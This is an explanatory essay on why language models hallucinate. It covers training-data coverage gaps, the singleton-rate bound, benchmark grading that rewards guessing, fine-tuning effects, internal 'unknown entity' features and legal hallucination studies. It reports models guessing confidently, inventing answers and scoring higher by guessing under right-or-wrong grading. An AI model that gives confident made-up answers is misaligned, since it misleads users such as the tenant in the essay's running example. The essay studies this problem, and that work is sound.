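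These gains are small. PubMedQA's standard test has 500 questions, so 1.6 points is eight questions. The test also normally supplies a research paper's abstract and asks for a yes, no or maybe, so it partly tests reading. The maths and science sites raised the score on health and science claims by 1.1 points, which Fan and colleagues treat as noise. I think medical sites probably helped a little. Filtering out medical text altogether, as other researchers have done, is a cleaner test of its effect.

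An opt-out is also only a stand-in for a paywall. Of the nine sites in Fan and colleagues' medical group, only JAMA Network keeps much of its material for subscribers. Most of the others are free consumer sites such as WebMD and Healthline, and BioMed Central publishes open-access journals. References such as UpToDate were probably missing from both versions of the corpus, so the experiment could not measure their value. An opt-out also does not always reflect a publisher's considered decision. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) points out that the signal can come from a site's platform, a setting or a copied file.

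The size of the models matters even more. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-choice questions about New York Times articles, and their models got between 27% and 30% right. GPT-4o got 89.8% without seeing the articles. Some of GPT-4o's score may come from good guessing, but results from models that score barely above chance can't show how much a large model would lose.

Token counts may also understate the loss of rare facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, dropped 809 of 2,664 questions because their reference pages were on sites that used opt-out controls. That is 30.4% of the questions, compared with 8% of the tokens in Fan and colleagues' corpus. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that niche facts depend more on these sites than general text does. The benchmark therefore excludes the facts most likely to show the effects of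 opt-outs.

### When sources disagree

A training corpus often contains conflicting versions of a fact. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied whether models recall the different versions. They looked for disagreements among web pages that a standard quality filter would discard, and kept those where independent sources supported each version. From 402 such disagreements they wrote 1,094 questions. They prompted 32 models to give every version they could recall and to say so if they could recall none.

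The best model, Kimi-K3, gave both versions for 52.4% of the questions, gave only one for 45.3%, and failed on the remaining 2.4%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well. Across all the models, complete answers were much rarer for government and civic affairs (12.0%) than for people, organisations and events (38.7%).

To see whether exposure predicted these results, Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each version in an open web corpus. They then fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of one count while holding the other fixed:

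$$\text{share}_i=a+b\,M_i+c\,m_i+e_i$$

The left side of the formula is the share of models that gave a certain type of answer to question $i$, such as a one-sided one. $M_i$ and $m_i$ are the logarithms of the document counts for the more common and less common versions, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. $b$ and $c$ are the estimated effects, $a$ is a constant, and $e_i$ is the part the formula doesn't explain.

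When exposure to the more common version was one standard deviation higher, one-sided answers were 14.2 percentage points more frequent and failures 10.2 points less frequent. The same increase for the less common version was associated with 15.1 points more complete answers and 15.4 points fewer one-sided answers. Greater exposure to the more common version was therefore associated with some knowledge of the subject, and greater exposure to the less common version with knowledge that sources disagree. These results don't establish causation, and the exposure counts come from a substitute corpus.

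An answer that gives only one side can be correct. One question in the benchmark is how many New Zealand MPs voted for a marriage bill at its first reading. Some reports said 78 and others gave the corrected figure of 80, but a model that answered only "80" would get partial credit. Many of the subjects are famous, including Mother Teresa and Marilyn Monroe, so the benchmark covers neglected web pages better than it covers obscure facts. The regression is still relevant to Port Ellery, where a blog's "about a month" may have many more copies than the ordinance's 21 days.

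### Frequency and confidence

Nearly all of this research measures accuracy, so it can show that a model is more likely to be wrong about a rare fact, but not whether its answer will sound confident. If confidence fell along with accuracy, thin coverage in the training data would be less dangerous, because users would have some warning.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed certain films, who performed certain songs and where certain basketball players were born. They measured confidence directly, as the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. As stand-ins for frequency in the training text, they counted the Wikipedia language editions covering a person or place, and the Wikipedia articles mentioning it together with the subject of the question.

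When models gave wrong answers about films and songs, they were generally more confident if Wikipedia often mentioned the wrong answer alongside the subject. For example, a model asked who directed a film may name its producer. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, the correlation between confidence and how often Wikipedia mentioned the two together was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after adjusting for the other measures of popularity. The correlation was weaker for most of the other models and largely disappeared for basketball players, whose birthplaces few articles mentioned.

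On the basketball questions, ChatGPT instead kept giving the same well-known cities. Only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, and the typical wrong city was much better known than the right one. For films, the typical wrong director was less well known than the right one, so models don't always err towards better-known names. The models are also old, and the ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5. But if the pattern for films and songs holds for local law, the Port Ellery tenant would be especially likely to get a confident "30 days", because so many pages mention that number alongside tenants' deposits.

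## Why a model guesses when it lacks a fact

Thin coverage explains why a model lacks a fact, but not why it answers anyway when it could say "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, offer a two-part explanation. They prove that learning to predict text makes a model produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none. They also argue that later training doesn't get rid of these falsehoods because most tests reward guessing, though the evidence for this part is weaker.

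### From writing to checking

The theorem relies on the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. It divides all the plausible texts a model might write into valid texts, $V$, which include "I don't know", and errors, $E$. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text, which the argument assumes to be free of errors, and let $\hat p$ be the distribution of texts that the base model (the model before post-training) writes. The model's error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the probability that it writes something in $E$.

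Now imagine a test with a single yes-or-no question, "Is this output valid?" Half the items are valid texts drawn from $p$, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any base model can take this test. It answers "valid" if it gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

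$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid texts, so the fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term is

$$\delta=\bigl|\hat p(T)-p(T)\bigr|,$$

where $T$ is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$. It measures how far the model's total probability for those texts differs from their true share of the training distribution.

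The proof covers the two mistakes a model can make on the test. If the model accepts an error, it must give that error a probability above $1/|E|$. The error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the model rejects a valid text, it gives that text too little probability to pass the $1/|E|$ threshold. But when $\delta$ is small, the model still puts about the right total probability on the texts below the threshold. The valid ones among them can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, so the rest is on errors.

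Ordinary training tends to make $\delta$ small. If a model gave the texts in $T$ too much or too little probability overall, scaling all those probabilities by a single factor would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that change. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration that concerns how often the model writes certain texts, not whether its stated confidence in an answer is right.

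The theorem helps explain which errors a base model makes. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell "greetings" from "greatings" and will rarely write the wrong one. But no pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can do no better than chance at judging whether a proposed date is correct, and will nearly always be wrong when it writes a date itself.

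### Facts seen exactly once

To turn this into an error rate, one needs to know how often a model will face facts that its corpus lacks. Those facts can't be counted directly, but a method that originated with Alan Turing, and that I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates how often they come up. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once. A statement picked at random then has a 20% chance of being about someone the other 999 don't mention. So the next statement added to the corpus has about a 20% chance of being about someone the corpus doesn't mention.

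*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applied this estimate to models that write without being given a question. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to answers of "I don't know". In their version, each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of all the others, so that no other fact gives a clue to it. The singleton rate is

$$\mathrm{sr}=\frac{|S|}{N},$$

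where $S$ is the set of questions that the training data answers exactly once and $N$ is the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta ,$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$.

For birthdays, each question has 364 wrong answers. If the singleton rate is 20%, $N$ is 100 million and $\delta$ is zero, the bound is

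$$0.200-0.005-0.015=0.180.$$

The base model will therefore be wrong at least 18% of the time on questions that resemble its training data. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone would be 0.90 and the bound would be useless. The bound is also useless if even one question has only two or three plausible wrong answers, which may be true of questions about deposit deadlines.

The errors in this result come from facts missing from the training data, not from facts that appear there once. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describes a model that reproduces every answer it has seen even once and errs only on questions whose answers it has never seen. Its error rate is still close to the singleton rate, because that rate estimates how often such questions come up. Training can't depend on answers that the corpus lacks,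 so those answers can be treated as if they were drawn after training. Real models also fail to reproduce many facts they have seen once or twice, which adds errors that the theorem doesn't count.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in bigram models, which are simple enough to control fully because they choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows a hallucination rate below that share because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

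Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small, old language models, which means they trained them further on a smaller set of examples, in this case invented biographies. Fewer one-off facts again meant fewer hallucinations. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%, but late repetition made them more common in both GPT-2 models. So one-off facts seem to matter, but the singleton rate alone doesn't predict how often a given model will be wrong.

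The theorem also cannot explain every well-known kind of hallucination. Books and articles usually appear many times in a corpus, on publishers' sites, in catalogues and in other works' references, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. If they are right, an invented citation to a well-known work is weak evidence that the work was missing from the training data.

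### When the questions come from the missing material

The bound assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when the assumption fails. Specialists' questions will often differ from the training text in a way that raises the error rate. If facts missing from the corpus account for 1% of questions that resemble the training text, the bound is about 1%. But a housing lawyer might ask half of their questions about ordinances that the corpus lacks, and the model would have to guess or abstain on those.

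The Good–Turing estimate has a related problem because it treats the corpus as a random sample. A town code behind a login has no chance of entering that sample. A corpus could have almost no facts that appear only once and still lack all of Port Ellery's law, so a low singleton rate is poor evidence of good coverage in a specialist field.

The theorem also applies only to base models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. This is consistent with the theorem because such a program would imitate ordinary text badly, so its $\delta$ would be large. Post-training can make a model more like this program by teaching it to say "I don't know" where ordinary text would give an answer.

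Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that any model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. Their proof, like the original theorem, assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

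That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but too strong for many other subjects. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that structure in scientific fields makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others. If a model's guesses about those statements are true with probability $\gamma$, it makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ correct guesses for every false one. In their experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on more one-off facts made more correct predictions about unseen cases. Law has structure too, and a model that guesses "30 days" for an unknown town may usually be right.

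### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, so the theorem can't explain why finished products still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, though perhaps less than it would give a passable answer containing factual errors.

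They illustrate the effect with two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three columns of figures are their results. The last column shows the score, in percentage points, with one point deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
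| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With the penalty for errors, o4-mini scores far lower, but even GPT-5-mini scores below zero, which is the score a model would get if it never answered.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model has probability $q$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

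$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* misprinted it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect $0.80-0.20\times3=0.20$ points. A model that is 70% sure can expect $0.70-0.30\times3=-0.20$ points and should abstain. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case $t=0$, where the penalty is zero and guessing always pays.

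Exam boards have used such penalties on people for decades. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, and that existing benchmarks should adopt the rule instead of leaving it to separate hallucination tests that few people look at. Stating the penalty lets one model do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains, whereas otherwise the model has to guess how much caution the grading rewards.

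To test the incentives, researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with a simple safeguard. Each model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The table shows average scores per question without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
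| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models based on accuracy alone, but would adopt it if the scoring included the penalty. The safeguard also raised scores when the researchers told the models that errors carried no penalty, but in that test they had replaced it with a procedure that picked the better of the two answers, so the result doesn't show that abstaining improves scores. Most of the benefit comes from having a penalty at all, since the safeguard raised all four scores even when the graders applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models.

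None of this proves that right-or-wrong grading causes models to guess. The paper doesn't include the obvious experiment, which is to train the same model under two grading rules and compare the results. Developers can also reward abstention in their own training even if public leaderboards don't, and OpenAI seems to have done something like this, since GPT-5-mini left 63% of questions unanswered. Still, developers choose between versions of a model partly by their headline scores, so the grading probably has some effect on guessing.

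### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The examples used in post-training may also encourage guessing. Suppose a lawyer writes a sample answer saying that Port Ellery landlords have 21 days, and the base model has never seen the ordinance. Fine-tuning on that answer might teach the model the 21-day figure, but it might also teach the model to give a precise figure when asked about a place it knows nothing about.

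In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it more likely to hallucinate as it eventually learns them, according to the summary in *PRISM* (2026). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that hallucinations in those experiments could become less common at first and more common only later. Also in 2024, Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning, according to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). If those examples all gave specific answers, the model will tend to give one too. By the same logic, examples that answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" should teach it to abstain.

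More recent work suggests that learning new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model taught that an invented city, "Bergadena", is in Greece began to make errors about real cities such as Milan. The errors didn't appear when the researchers used a code, "Loc_fcfb42", instead of a city-like name, even when they taught the model many new facts. They conclude that new facts interfere mainly with stored facts that the model represents in a similar way. If this holds for law, a firm that fine-tunes a model on Port Ellery's ordinances could make it less accurate about those of neighbouring towns.

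The two mechanisms need somewhat different remedies. For interference, the same researchers recommend self-distillation, which uses the model's own earlier outputs to keep it from drifting, or freezing some of the weights when the model doesn't need to learn new facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) instead changes the training examples. It classifies each claim in a sample answer as known or unknown to the base model and adjusts the answer accordingly, so that fine-tuning no longer trains the model to imitate knowledge it lacks. This method reduced hallucinations and preserved the model's general abilities.

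### What fills the gap

When a model lacks a fact, it uses the rest of the question to fill the gap with the nearest common pattern, as with the tenant's "30 days". If the question is about a town's rule, that pattern is likely to be the rule of the state or of a bigger city. In medicine, it might be the usual adult dose, even when a rare condition calls for a different one.

The idea that a model fills the gap with a larger jurisdiction's rule in particular is inferred from how prediction works, and there is little direct evidence for it. The closest evidence is from Ghosal and colleagues (2024), whose work *PRISM* also summarises. They found that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can weaken a model's use of cues about the specific subject, so that it gives generic but plausible answers even when it has stored the right one. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT kept naming well-known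 cities as basketball players' birthplaces, which looks like a similar effect.

Guesses vary when there is no common pattern to follow. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and got "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A user who compared those answers would know something was wrong. Comparing answers might not help the tenant, because all three chatbots could say "30 days" when asked about the deposit. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested would fail in the same way, because two guesses of "30 days" agree.

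Penalties for errors may not help the tenant either. Suppose the corpus covers 50 other towns in the state, and 44 follow the 30-day rule while six have their own. A model that knows nothing about Port Ellery except its state could reasonably be 88% confident in "30 days". With a confidence threshold of 75%, it should answer, and across many such towns it would be right about 88% of the time. But all its errors would fall on the towns with unusual rules, including Port Ellery. Only a stricter threshold, such as 90%, would make it abstain.

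The model's 88% confidence measures how common the 30-day rule is and contains no information about Port Ellery. It will also be too high if people are more likely to ask about local rules where those rules are unusual. If 20 of every 50 questions came from towns with their own limits, the model would still be 88% confident in "30 days" but right only 60% of the time.

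## How a model recognises unfamiliar names and subjects

If a model had an internal signal that it had learned nothing about Port Ellery, it could use that signal to decline to answer instead of giving the state's rule. Researchers have found such signals in several models, but the signals mostly track whether a name or broad subject is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model has learned the particular fact a user wants.

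### Markers for known and unknown names

A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible lists, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used this tool to look for features that mark a name as known or unknown. They took the names of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database. They asked three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, for details such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They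 discarded the rest.

For each feature they computed a separation score,

$$s^{\text{unknown}}=f^{\text{unknown}}-f^{\text{known}},$$

where $f^{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown names that activate the feature and $f^{\text{known}}$ is the share of known names that do. A feature that responds to 70% of unknown films and 10% of known ones would score 0.60 for films. The researchers chose the feature whose worst score across the four types of name was highest, which ruled out features that worked only for films or only for cities. They chose a feature for known names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

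In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature and "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature. The same happened with "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often each feature was active on them.

| Model | Unknown-name feature | Known-name feature |
|---|---|---|
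| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

In both Gemma models, the unknown-name feature missed almost half of the new songs. Some of these titles may have appeared in the training data, since songs often share titles with older works. The features' activity had almost no correlation with how predictable each token was, so they don't simply respond to unusual strings of text.

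To test whether the models use these features, Ferrando and colleagues changed the internal numbers at the name and the tokens just after the question:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d.$$

Here $x$ is the original list of numbers, $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. The same push made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often.

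Strengthening the known-name feature had less effect, reducing refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. Even so, it led Gemma to make up an answer about "Wilson Brown", a nonexistent player it normally declined to answer questions about. These interventions were about twice as large as the model's own internal signal, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they matter in ordinary use.

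The features seem to affect how much information the model uses about a name. Components called attention heads normally copy facts associated with the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads draw less on the name, even when the name was very familiar to the model. The effect was clear in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B but weak for the top feature in Gemma 2 9B.

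Asking the model directly is a poor way to read the marker. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar names.

### Declining as the default

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in Gemma's base version, but the features also affected when the chat version declined to answer. The researchers suggest that post-training taught the model to decline by using a signal it already had.

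In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They found circuits that make the model decline questions by default, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. A question about a familiar subject activates features that inhibit those circuits, so the model answers.

If this is right, a completely unfamiliar name is fairly safe, because nothing switches off the default refusal. A name is more dangerous when the model recognises it but has learned little about it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the work, gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the fact in question, and the model then answers from whatever else it has learned.

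A model may recognise the names of many laws without having seen all their provisions. The Clean Air Act, for example, appears on so many web pages that its name would probably switch off the model's default refusal to answer, even if a lawyer asked about an obscure subsection that was missing from the training data. This is an inference, since Ferrando and colleagues tested players, films, cities and songs, not statutes. But their definition of a known name shows how it could happen, because a city counts as known if the model gets its country and population right, even if the model has never seen any of the city's by-laws.

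If hardly any pages mention Port Ellery, its unfamiliar name might lead the model to refuse to answer, which would be the best outcome for the tenant. But if the town is a popular resort with thousands of pages about its harbour and restaurants, the name will be familiar and the tenant will probably get "30 days". Extra text about a place could therefore stop the model from refusing, even if none of that text covers the local law.

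These internal signals also respond to things other than knowledge. A 2025 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that when the model played a child, its "I don't know" feature became more active, even though it knew the answer. A feature for difficult problems also affected the "unknown answer" signal.

### A model that answers by default

Not every model declines to answer by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested three small open models on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The table shows the results for one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, on questions about events before and after its training cut-off.

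| Type of question | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cut-off | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure, before the cut-off | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| After the cut-off | 95 | 246 | 147 |

Qwen got two thirds of the obscure earlier facts wrong and never declined to answer. Nearly all the later questions named a year, and its refusals almost always opened with a phrase about its knowledge cut-off. The date in the question therefore seems to have triggered the refusals, rather than the unfamiliarity of the facts. A tenant's question about deposits usually contains no date, so it would probably not trigger a refusal.

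Kazei then looked at the models' internal numbers just before the first word of the answer. In Qwen, a simple classifier used these numbers to predict whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. It was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only information about the question. The advantage was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which could be due to chance.

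In a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features applied to Qwen, one feature was active on all 147 refusals. Strengthening it on 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly made a refusal phrase the most likely opening every time. But only about a third of the full responses were refusals, and the rest went on to answer the question. Forcing the model to begin with such a phrase had the same effect, so the feature seems to control little beyond how an answer starts.

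Pushing Qwen the other way, along a direction the classifier found, changed as many as 77% of a sample of refusals into wrong answers. It rarely changed a refusal into a right answer, which suggests that Qwen mostly lacked those facts. The push left at least 93% of right answers intact.

Kazei found no comparable feature for invented answers. The features most typical of wrong answers reflected the topic or the phrasing of the question. He concludes that a model inventing an answer is answering as usual, but with a fact missing. If so, there may be no distinct internal signal for detecting when a model makes something up.

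That conclusion is less secure than the finding about refusals. Kazei searched one dictionary at one layer of one model, and the dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the model's internal states. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, Ferrando and colleagues did find something closer to an alarm, a feature that responded to text about undisclosed or unknown information. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the feature's activity before the answer could be used to pick out the wrong one about 73% of the time. An automated audit of the benchmark also flagged 22 of the 400 later questions it checked as having a wrong reference answer or a false premise, though these errors couldn't cause a refusal to be counted as an invention or the reverse.

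Post-training probably determines which default a model has. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the later questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with about a third for Qwen. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently and wrongly, and used them in post-training. Qwen's documentation describes no such step. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence at best.

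Llama's internal numbers also contained more information than Qwen's about whether an answer would be right. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, a classifier using them beat the best text-only classifier by 24.9 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen. A Qwen model larger than Llama 3.2 3B had an advantage of only 5.8 points, so size doesn't explain the difference.

### Errors about facts the model knows

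A marker for unfamiliar names can't help when the model knows the fact and still gets it wrong. Simhi and colleagues tried to separate these errors from errors of ignorance. They asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six of a model's answers were right, and as unknown if none was. On a set of trivia questions, about two thirds of the facts counted as known and about 30% as unknown, with very few in between.

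The researchers then reworded the instructions before each question. Some versions told the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and one included typing errors and suggested that a mediocre score would do. Depending on the model and wording, the models gave wrong answers for between 4% and 14% of the facts they had shown they could recall. Llama, for example, normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate.

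To check how they had sorted the errors, Simhi and colleagues pushed the models' internal numbers in the direction typical of right answers. This can't supply a missing fact, so it should correct only errors about facts the models have stored. On the trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors about known facts and 5% to 7% of the errors of ignorance. The gap supports the distinction, but the corrected errors of ignorance suggest that the models had stored a few of the "missing" facts.

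Models also made some of these errors about known facts with high certainty, and post-training seems to make the problem worse. About 20% of such errors began with a token that the model gave a probability of at least 0.5 in Mistral's base version, and at least 0.9 in its chat version. Methods that abstain when certainty is low, including those that sample several answers, worked well overall but much less well on these cases. The researchers provoked the errors on purpose, so the percentages don't show how common such errors are in everyday use.

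### Models trained without medical text

Coverage gaps can affect a large part of a field, not just individual names. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from a training corpus and tested what the resulting models could do. They wanted to find ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of models and used medicine as a harmless stand-in, but the experiment also created a deliberate coverage gap.

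They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and compared three ways of filtering it. Document filtering dropped whole pages that a classifier judged to be medical. Token masking let the model read medical words but never trained it to predict them. Token removal replaced those words with a placeholder. "Medical" covered symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and human physiology, but not wellness, public health, pregnancy or psychiatry, so the filtered corpora kept plenty of general health writing.

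The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on non-medical subjects, with a slight loss in biology after token filtering. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

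Rathi and Radford then asked chat versions of the models common health questions and used Claude Sonnet 4 to mark the answers. The models with token filtering answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, or as little as a twentieth according to one of the paper's captions. When asked how adults get botulism, the masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model with document filtering gave Salmonella, E. coli and undercooked meat, which is also wrong but much easier to believe. The paper prints the models' answers to five randomly chosen questions, and none of the answers is a refusal.

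The botulism answers suggest, from only five questions, that a partial gap may mislead people more than a complete one. Document filtering left medical words scattered through pages on other subjects, so the model could learn the vocabulary without much of the content. Real coverage gaps resemble document filtering more than token removal, because a crawler misses whole documents while other pages still mention them.

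The filtered models lacked medical knowledge but could still recognise medical text. A simple classifier using their internal numbers separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as one using the unfiltered model's numbers, and the small gap shrank as the models grew. Telling medical subfields apart was harder. Among models with 61 million parameters, the classifier was much worse at separating neurology papers from infectious disease papers with the token-filtered models than with the unfiltered model or the one with document filtering.

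In the last experiment, Rathi and Radford trained each of the largest models to answer health questions with a one-sentence refusal and other requests normally, then tested it on new examples. The model with token removal declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever declined anything else. The masked model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one on health questions. The model with document filtering declined other requests nearly as often as health questions.

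A model doesn't need to know a subject to learn to decline questions about it. The researchers think that token removal made this easier because the model only had to separate words it had been trained on from words it hadn't. They add that this distinction wouldn't let a developer set different rules for different parts of the missing subject. The training also required the researchers to know what was missing, which they did because they had removed it themselves. Developers have no list of the documents that a crawler failed to collect.

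Medicine is also unusually easy to recognise as a subject, because it has so much of its own vocabulary. A rare disease with a distinctive name might stand out for the same reason. Port Ellery's ordinance probably wouldn't, since "landlord", "deposit" and "days" are all common words in the corpus. Only the town's name could indicate to the model that it lacks the rule.

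## Errors about law by jurisdiction, court and case

Law is a good field for testing whether thin coverage in training data leads to errors, because courts and legislatures do much the same work everywhere but people write far more about some than others. If coverage matters, models should make fewer errors about the Supreme Court than about district courts, and fewer about national statutes than about state ones. Researchers have found roughly this pattern, though none could inspect the models' training data, and some exceptions are hard to explain by coverage.

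Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, distinguish between legal answers that cite sources that don't exist, cite real sources that don't support the claim, apply law from the wrong jurisdiction, or rely on outdated rules. In their main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A 30-day rule for appeals does exist, but another clause gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who checked only that the cited rule exists would wrongly accept 30 days as the answer.

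### Cases from the federal courts

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which much of the later work cites, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 without retrieval. The test used 14 kinds of question about 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of American federal court: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts. The easiest questions asked which court had decided a case or who had written the opinion. Harder ones asked for a quotation from the opinion or a precedent it cited, and the hardest included questions about the case's central holding, meaning the legal principle it stands for.

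For nine of the tasks, the researchers could check answers against existing records. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it conflicted with the legal facts, and they counted the rare refusals as non-hallucinations. The hallucination rate was 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2.

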